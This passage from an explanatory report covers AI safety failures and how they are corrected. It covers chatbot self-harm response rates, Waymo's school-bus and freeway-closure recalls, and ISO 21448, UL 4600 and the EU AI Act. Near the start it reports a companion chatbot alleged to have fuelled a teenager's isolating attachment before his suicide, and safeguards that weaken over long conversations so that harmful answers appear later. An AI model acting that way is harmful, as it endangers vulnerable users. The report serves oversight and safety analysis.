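| OpenAI, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide | 77% (GPT-5, August version) | 91% (GPT-5, October version) |
| Anthropic, single messages with clear signs of risk | 97.2% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 98.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
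| Anthropic, longer conversations | 56% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 86% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Each percentage is the share of responses that met the company's own standard, so the two companies' results are not comparable. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, and its models presumably do better in ordinary ones. The clinicians OpenAI asked to judge responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Both companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current performance.

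Independent tests are narrower. In one, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times (*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, 2025). None of the three directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk, where the right response is less obvious.

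The gap between single messages and longer conversations is more worrying, because a crisis can build over months. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a companion chatbot on Character.AI over ten months and withdrew from his family and friends. He died by suicide in February 2024, and a lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had fuelled the attachment. A classifier that checks one message at a time could miss such a change even if it classified every message correctly. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so an assistant may refer someone to a helpline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later.

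## Correcting a system after an unforeseen event

When a person settles a doubtful case for a machine, the machine's software usually stays the same, so it will be no better prepared next time. Somebody has to correct the system afterwards. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and the National Academies' 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning both call for a continuing loop of such corrections. For a fleet of driverless taxis, the work divides roughly like this:

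| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the novelty | Noticing that the system has met something it was not ready for | Onboard monitors, remote staff, passengers, police, the public |
| Characterise it | Working out what kind of event it was and why the system mishandled it | The company's engineers |
| Collect data | Finding or creating more examples | The fleet, human labellers, simulation teams |
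| Retrain | Changing the model or the rules around it | The company's engineers |
| Revalidate | Testing the new behaviour and retesting the old | Test engineers, then a safety committee |
| Redeploy | Installing the new version in stages and watching the results | Operations staff |

In the United States, a company that runs driverless taxis does nearly all of the correction itself. NHTSA does not approve driving software before release, but it can investigate afterwards and press for a recall. In a recall, the company usually installs new software on cars it owns, which seldom go to a garage, and files a public report about the defect.

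How well a correction works depends largely on how engineers characterise the event. If they conclude that a car misread a ramp sign, they will collect pictures of ramp signs and test the car on ramps. That won't help much if the car's real difficulty is with closed roads in general.

### How an update set off the school bus violations

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA on recall 25E084, the new predictions caused some cars that were yielding to a school bus to classify themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle. These cars then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

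Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then continued past a bus. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. The company's Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix (an update outside the normal release schedule) on 30 October, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The first corrected car was on the road 44 days after the first known event. Waymo knew of no collisions but counted 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, the last during the rollout.

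People outside the company had also detected the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a Waymo that came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing evidence that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. By then the fix was in place, and the company believed the fix had "meaningfully improved performance", as Shepardson (2025) reports in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

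### Violations after the fix

The school district in Austin was less satisfied. It had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year. The Robot Report says five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, though some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were boarding or leaving buses. On 24 November, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so.

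On 12 January 2026, a stopped Waymo drove past a bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Nothing in the NTSB's preliminary account suggests that the car was trying to get out of the bus's way. The November hotfix, as Waymo described it, did not address the reason this car passed the bus, so an incomplete rollout can't explain the incident. The district reported another passing two days later, of a bus on a special-needs route.

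On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

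Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period after the fix covers most of a year. If Waymo's cars had passed 20 buses in those two months and 30 in the nine school months that followed, 60% of the violations would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen by two thirds. Waymo's fleet also grew, so the rate per encounter would have fallen further. Still, a fix that removed the problem would have left almost no violations.

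The eight months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires someone to record the violation and pursue it. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a better measure. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each car in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

### Closed freeway lanes, three times in one year

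Waymo went through the correction loop more than once for freeway driving. The entries up to June come from its NHTSA filings on recall 26E035, and those for the autumn incidents come from Rivers's account of the later filing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them |
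| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on recall 26E035, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Another three |
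| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

When Waymo first reported the June recall to NHTSA, it had not finished the remedy and promised improvements in general terms. The 2 July version of the report is more specific. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in a construction zone, which would help even if the first two changes failed. Waymo added better information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

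Press reports date Waymo's return to freeways to July instead of June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives that month, and on 29 July Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described the return as just beginning. Waymo probably started on a small scale in June, before the last cars had the new software, and brought back most passenger trips later. It extended freeway service to Austin in September.

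The dates in November are harder to reconcile. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that, according to a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, the day before the traffic break on Interstate 280. This was the incident on US 101 near Burlingame. The federal filing lists three incidents on 9 November. These could involve the same three cars, with one of the dates wrong. But 5 November falls within the filing's earlier period, so the Burlingame cars may be among those in the eight incidents listed for that period, and three more cars may have entered closed lanes four days later. The second reading seems more likely because it allows both dates to be correct. Rivers gives no location for the incidents of 9 November, which may have happened outside California.

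### What California and Waymo said

The DMV announced its order the following Tuesday. According to CBS News, the DMV complained that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The order will stay in force until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. This requires more than a fix for the two incidents the DMV cited.

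Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. This was its second such pause since it began offering these trips in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The company says it is working with the state to resume the service and will keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It attributes the closed-lane incidents to "unusual circumstances", per The Straits Times, and stresses that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

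The absence of collisions is only weak evidence of low risk. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 11 entries without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to about 24% per entry, or more if several cars entered the same closure. The description "unusual" is also somewhat doubtful. Road crews routinely close freeway lanes, often at night, and people work in them on foot, although closed lanes are a small part of all freeway driving.

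As of 30 November, Waymo was still developing a remedy, according to Rivers. Until it has one, it is keeping the cars off freeways, a precaution it took within a day in May. During the school bus episode, by contrast, it left the cars in service while it prepared the hotfix.

### Why a fix can fail

A change to one behaviour can disturb another. Waymo's filing on the school buses directly supports this explanation, since the feature for priority vehicles had caused no known problem of this kind until the company changed its prediction software. Predictions about other road users affect most of what a car does, so an improvement for lane changes may alter how the car behaves beside a bus. The June freeway fix carried a similar risk, because giving more weight to construction zones means relatively less weight for other hazards. No filing suggests that this shift caused the autumn incidents.

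A fix can also cover only the recorded instances of a problem, not the whole class. The two series of incidents support this fairly well. In April, the cars missed signs on ramps, and Waymo gave them better information about planned closures. In May, cars already on the freeway entered closed lanes by passing between cones. The 13 incidents in those two months took place on only three dates, so engineers had fewer than 13 independent examples. Waymo also widened its description of the defect, from "construction zones" in June to closed freeway lanes in November.

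Waymo wrote that the June remedy would improve the software's response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". If the improvement depended on that condition, it may not have helped in the traffic break, where patrol cars were weaving across open lanes. The school bus remedy was similarly narrow. It stopped the car from putting courtesy ahead of the requirement to wait for a school bus, but a car can be required to wait for other reasons. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped for a police officer and then moved off too early, although the cause may have been quite different.

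The explanation that revalidation used only known scenarios has the least direct support. In its report on the school buses, Waymo mentions "successful validation" but gives no method. Some reliance on known scenarios is hard to avoid because testing on the road is slow. Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 stopped school buses each school day, and the old software mishandled one in 1,000. By the rule of three, the new software would have to handle 30,000 encounters without a failure, which would take 30 school days, to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000. Waymo began installing its hotfix six days after deciding to deploy it, so it probably relied mostly on simulations, recorded drives or staged tests. These are much faster but cover only situations that somebody recorded or thought of.

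Waymo's answers to NHTSA's December 2025 request could settle some of this. NHTSA asked for every relevant test, with its pass criteria and results, and every relevant software change made since March 2020 or planned for the next 120 days. It also defined the problem more broadly than the recall did, as passing any school bus that is preparing to load, loading or finishing, or has its stop arm out. Because this definition is based on the outcome, it also covers causes that engineers have not yet found, including a wrong answer from a remote agent.

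The freeway problem may have returned for other reasons. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth. If some of the autumn incidents involved sixth-generation cars, the earlier fix may not have carried over to them properly. Waymo may also have got the software right for most closures but underestimated how many closures its growing fleet would encounter.

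### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Traditional safety standards for cars deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor or a program that crashes. In the incidents above, the cars may have worked as designed. The international standard ISO 21448 (2022), on *safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise without such faults, because a design or specification is inadequate or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

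The standard divides all the scenarios a system could meet into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a red light that the car handles correctly | Area 2: a type of lane closure that the car is known to enter |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd event that nobody has considered but the car handles safely | Area 3: a type of lane closure that nobody knows the car will enter |

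Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. They can analyse a known hazard, change the design or restrict where the system operates, and then test the result. They first have to find unknown hazards, for example through long drives on varied roads or randomised simulations. Nobody can show that area 3 is empty, so developers aim to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard therefore also calls for developers to keep watching for new hazards once the system is in service.

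"Known" here means known to the developers, not present in the training data. A fleet may have recorded hundreds of examples of a scenario that no engineer has recognised as dangerous. A new release can also move a scenario from one area to another. Stopped school buses were surely a known scenario at Waymo, and the company linked no earlier violations to this defect. The August 2025 update made the scenario hazardous without anyone realising it, which put this behaviour in area 3 until engineers identified the cause in October. A scenario that has passed its tests therefore stays in area 1 only while the software and the surroundings don't change in ways that affect it.

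### Safety cases and monitoring under UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, addresses the same difficulty through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard lists topics that the argument has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no single test that a vehicle has to pass. Philip Koopman, whose argument about heavy-tailed surprises appeared earlier, led the work on its first draft.

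A safety case can be persuasive and still rest on a false assumption, so UL 4600 requires developers to check its claims against what happens in service, using *safety performance indicators*. These are measurements with thresholds that show when a claim no longer holds. Suppose a developer claims that its cars illegally pass at most one stopped school bus in 100,000. At that rate, the expected number of illegal passings in 20 school days with 1,000 encounters each is 0.2. If the fleet passes three buses in that time, the claim is very probably wrong, and the developer has reason to act before any child is hurt. Three or more passings would occur by chance only about once in 900 such periods if the claim were true.

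Waymo did something like this when it investigated the rising number of school bus events in October 2025. But indicators cover only what someone chose to count, so a company that counts collisions and hard braking might have no indicator for entering a closed lane smoothly at full speed. Reports from passengers, police and road crews can help identify events that the indicators miss. In May, for example, a passenger told CBS News that his Waymo had driven through a construction zone and sped up, with police in pursuit.

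Neither standard is generally binding on American robotaxi companies. But California now requires a structured safety case for a permit, under rules it approved in April 2026, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Manufacturers of light vehicles must also complete 50,000 test miles in each phase. By the rule of three, a failure that never occurred in those miles could still occur as often as about once every 17,000 miles, so the safety case has to rest on much more than mileage.

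The rules help with some events that no safety case foresaw. Emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules as increasing oversight while also allowing driverless trucks in the state. An order to leave would have suited the Woodside fire, as long as officials had time to draw the boundary and the car had a safe way out.

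### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or education. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system in a safe state. The article identifies *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, as a risk.

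Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one possible way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the developer has to reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs will distort what it learns next.

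The Act also requires developers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. If they modify the system substantially, it may need a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the developer planned and documented before the first assessment are exempt. This exemption helps with routine retraining, but developers are unlikely to have planned their response to an unforeseen event.

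An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

Even then, Articles 14 and 15 won't apply directly to driverless cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules, though the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. For a robotaxi in Europe, the duty to handle an anomaly or reach a safe stop will therefore come mainly from vehicle law.
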